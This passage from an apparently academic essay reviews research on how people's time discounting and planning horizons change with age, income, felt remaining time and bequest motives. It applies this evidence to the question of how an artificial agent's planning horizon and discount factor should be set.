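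Read and Read (2004), in *Time discounting over the lifespan*, tested 123 people aged 19 to 89 and found that the oldest discounted most and the middle-aged least. Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, also found a U-shaped relation between age and discounting, in 242 Chinese participants.

Larger collections of data show almost no effect of age on discounting. In *Temporal discounting across adulthood*, Seaman, Abiodun and colleagues (2022) combined 37 studies with 104,737 participants. The correlation between age and discounting was −0.068, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.170 to 0.035. If the estimate were exactly right, age would account for less than half a percent of the variation in discounting between people. In 12 datasets with results for individual participants, they found little support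 for a U shape or any other curve.

A second meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, combined 125 effect sizes and found an overall effect of −0.04. This was statistically distinguishable from zero but within the range that counted as equivalent to no effect.

These averages don't rule out that people's discount rates change as they age. All the studies Seaman and colleagues combined were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people of different ages at one time. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old in such a study also grew up fifty years apart. If later generations are more patient than earlier ones were at the same age, that difference can hide a fall in each person's discount rate with age.

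Kureishi and colleagues could separate the effects of age and generation because they had answers from the same people over several years. They used a Japanese household survey from 2010 to 2018, with about 21,000 answers from people aged 25 to 80. Each year the survey asked how much people would want in 13 months instead of 10,000 yen (about $90) in one month. When all generations were pooled, discount rates rose slightly with age and then fell. Within each generation, however, discount rates fell with age, by about 1.3% of their value per year.

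A discount rate of ρ per year gives a horizon of ln 2/ρ years, the time within which half of the total weight lies. Average rates in the survey were between about 8% and 20%, which gives horizons of 3.5 to 9 years, far below the 25 to 80 years that Hutter's remark would allow these people. A 1.3% yearly fall in the discount rate would roughly double the horizon between the ages of 25 and 80, whereas a horizon proportional to age would more than triple.

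The fall could also have a cause other than ageing. Everyone in a panel gets a year older between one survey and the next, so a steady drift in the answers would look like an effect of age. That effect would look equally strong at all ages, which fits the remarkably straight decline that Kureishi and colleagues found. In their main analysis they adjusted only for the real interest rate, not for every change from year to year. But the decline remained when they adjusted for each calendar year separately and described the generations in other ways, which makes a shared drift less likely.

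### Income, mood and parenthood

Income may explain some of the disagreement. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) gave 596 Americans aged 20 to 80 a series of hypothetical choices, such as $1,250 now or $2,500 in a year. If someone chose to wait, the immediate amount went up for the next choice, and if they didn't, it went down. After six choices, the researchers could estimate what the delayed money was worth to that person. The delays ran from one month to ten years and the amounts from $150 to $30,000.

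Older people discounted less, but the correlation was only 0.13. Among participants aged 35 and over, the age difference appeared in low- and middle-income households but not in those with more than $80,000 a year. *Age, income and the discounting of delayed monetary losses* reports that, among 594 people weighing payments they would have to make in the future, discounting fell between the ages of 35 and 65 and then stayed about the same.

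Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to stress. Lack of money makes people discount more steeply, and older people tend to be emotionally steadier, so poverty affects their choices less. In an earlier study, the age difference among people with low incomes disappeared once they controlled for psychological distress. If this is right, older people discount less partly because they are calmer, not because they take a longer view of life.

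Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Normative Model of Delay Discounting Across the Lifespan*, offer an evolutionary explanation. They treat a reward as useful to the extent that it helps someone to have and raise children. The discount rate at a given age is then

risk of dying − growth rate of fertility − growth rate of parental investment

Suppose the risk of dying is 1% a year and fertility is rising by 3% a year. Ignoring parental investment, the discount rate is −2%, so a later reward is worth more than an immediate one. Once fertility is falling by 3% a year, the rate is 4%. If parental investment is still rising by 2% a year, the rate is only 2%.

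Lu and Wang ran this model with 7,560 combinations of settings. Discounting typically fell early in life and rose later. The turning point averaged between ages 35 and 40, depending on when parental investment peaked. They also compared 22 cultures and found less discounting where parents cared more about looking after their children (a correlation of −0.44).

The model gives a reason for a U shape, but there is little evidence for the later half of the U. Lu and Wang's own survey had 401 participants with an average age of 30, and none was older than 57. The comparison between cultures does not test the effect of age, and its correlation was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjusting for national income.

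### Felt remaining time

People may plan by how much time they feel they have left, which isn't the same as their age. This idea is central to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory. When people see their time as limited, they give priority to emotionally meaningful goals, such as time with close friends, because these are rewarding in the present. Goals with later benefits, such as learning a skill for a career, become less important to them.

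This suggests that older people should discount the future more steeply, but studies with money have mostly failed to find this. Shavit, Anderson and Carstensen (2023), in *Older Age Is Associated With Temporal Discounting of Time Use*, tested a reward closer to the theory by giving 120 people aged 22 to 96 a new laboratory task about emotional experience. Age was associated with discounting of how people used their time, but not with discounting of money.

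The difference makes sense if people see money as something others can use after they die. Someone who can't pass on an afternoon with an old friend can still leave $1,000 to a grandchild. Shavit and colleagues' result doesn't establish this explanation, but it shows why a discount rate for money is a poor measure of how much time people feel they have left.

The length of the delay should matter too. By the Gompertz curve above, an 80-year-old has about a 50% chance of living another ten years, compared with 99% for a 40-year-old. Over one month, their chances of survival hardly differ. Leverett, Garza and Seaman (2021) proposed in *The Effect of Delay Duration on Delay Discounting Across Adulthood* that studies disagree partly because they use different delays. Seaman and colleagues' meta-analysis doesn't support this, since the relation between age and discounting was much the same whether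 the delays were days, months or years.

People with less time left can also feel closer to their future selves. Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, asked 461 Americans aged 18 to 96 how connected they felt to themselves at distances of six months to ten years. The sense of connection faded less with distance in older people, who also discounted money less. A 20-year-old may have sixty years left but find it harder than a 70-year-old to picture who they will be in ten.

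### Planning periods and planning depth

Household surveys ask how far ahead people plan, which a discount rate doesn't directly measure. The US Survey of Consumer Finances, for example, asks which period matters most when a household plans its saving and spending. The answers range from the next few months to longer than ten years.

A question whose longest answer covers every horizon from eleven to eighty years can't show that people plan about as many years ahead as they have lived. Adults who did so would all give that answer, but so would adults with any other horizon in that range. Shorter answers would be evidence against a horizon equal to age, but they would still be compatible with Hutter's upper limit.

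In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) estimated how many moves ahead people search by fitting a search model to their moves in a version of four-in-a-row. Players searched deeper as they gained experience with the game.

Learning to search six moves ahead instead of four increases a player's lookahead depth, but not how much they care about winning later. The increase comes from practice at one task rather than from age, so a 20-year-old who has played a thousand games may search deeper than a 60-year-old beginner. This supports the idea that experience lengthens planning, but an agent's step count, like a person's age, would be a poor substitute for its experience of the task at hand.

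### Preference reversals

Many people would take $100 now over $120 in a year but prefer $120 in five years to $100 in four, even though the extra wait is a year in both cases. Green, Myerson and Macaux measured this effect over a range of amounts and delays in *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*. People discounted the later reward less when the sooner one was further away, and a curve similar to a hyperbola fitted their choices well.

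If these people's weights depend only on distance in time, Strotz's result implies that they will change their minds. Suppose their weights are hyperbolic, 1/(1 + κt), with κ = 0.25 per year. Then $100 in four years is worth $50 today and $120 in five years is worth $53, so the person plans to wait for the $120. Four years later, the $100 is available immediately and the $120 is still a year away, which makes it worth $96, so the person takes the $100. This switch is called a preference reversal.

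But the same weights can come from uncertainty about a constant risk of not being paid, in which case κ falls as time passes and the payment hasn't fallen through. If κ starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.125 after four years. The $120 is then worth $107, so the person waits for it as planned.

Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by asking people to choose on a single day, because both predict the same answers. They have to ask the same people again when the sooner payment is due. If people keep to their plan, that favours the uncertainty explanation. A switch is harder to interpret, because someone may have changed their plan in response to news, such as losing a job, which is not inconsistent.

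This risk can hardly be death. With κ = 0.25, a person acts as though there were a 20% chance of not receiving a payment due in one year, whereas a 40-year-old's risk of dying within the year is about 0.06%. Doubt about whether the other side will pay is a more plausible explanation, as is uncertainty about one's own future needs. Neither gives people a longer horizon merely because they are older. For example, a 60-year-old has no more evidence about a stranger than a 20-year-old does.

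### From human planning to a rule for agents

Human planning can support a rule for agents with no known end only if people's planning horizons do lengthen with age. The best evidence that they do is the Japanese panel, in which the financial planning horizon roughly doubled between the ages of 25 and 80. This is growth with about the 0.6th power of age, which differs only modestly from proportional growth within a human life. For an agent that has taken a million steps, a horizon equal to its age would be a million steps, while one equal to the 0.6th power of its age would be about 4,000.

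This difference matters because the exploring agent BayesExp is guaranteed to learn only if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Human data can't be used to distinguish the two rules, because adults' ages differ by a factor of only about four, while an agent's age can grow by a factor of millions.

The cause of the pattern would also have to apply to the agent. An agent gains experience, but it doesn't have children or a reason to become calmer about money as it ages. Experience is a good reason to plan further ahead, but Jiang and colleagues' work on imperfect models already supports that without reference to people. Their work also ties the horizon to the amount of relevant data, which can stop growing while the agent keeps aging.

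Even if people did lengthen their planning horizons with age for a reason that agents share, it might not be a good way to plan. People also show preference reversals, which nobody recommends building into agents. Recommending longer horizons with age would require evidence that people whose horizons lengthen do better by their own standards than people whose horizons don't.

People know roughly when their lives will end, so they are more like a machine that wears out than an agent with no known end. A person who cares only about their own life should shorten their horizon in old age, so the comparison with people supports Hutter's rule only if one leaves out the second half of life. Hutter says only that the resemblance gives his rule "some appeal", and the rest of his case, including the absence of a fixed time scale, doesn't depend on how people behave.

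### Length of life and length of concern

Many people also care about what happens after they die. Someone who buys life insurance gives up money now for a payment they will never see. Parents save for their children, and people start gardens, companies and research they don't expect to see completed.

One can include this by letting part of a reward's value survive the person. If S is the chance of being alive when the reward arrives, and h is the share of its value that remains if the person has died, then its weight, without any impatience, is

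S + h · (1 − S)

Suppose an 80-year-old plants a walnut tree that will bear well in 20 years. The Gompertz curve gives the planter about a 7% chance of living that long. If the planter cares only about eating the nuts, the harvest has a weight of 0.07. If nuts for the grandchildren count half as much, the weight is 0.53, and if they count in full, it is 1. The weight changes with how much the planter values the grandchildren's nuts, even though the planter's life expectancy is ten years in all three cases.

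So an old person's horizon can be much longer than their remaining life. h may also change over time, for example when a grandchild is born. This could hide the effect of rising mortality in studies that use money.

For agents, the same distinction limits the argument that γ should equal the chance of surviving each step, which assumes that nothing matters once the agent has stopped. Suppose a program manages a town's forest and has a 20% chance of being replaced each year. Felling a tree now earns 1, and felling it in 60 years earns 10. With γ = 0.8, the later sale is worth about 0.000015 today, so the program fells the tree now. But the town will still own the forest after replacing the program. As long as the next program leaves the trees standing, the risk of replacement is no reason to fell them early, and the designer should base γ on how much the town values later income.
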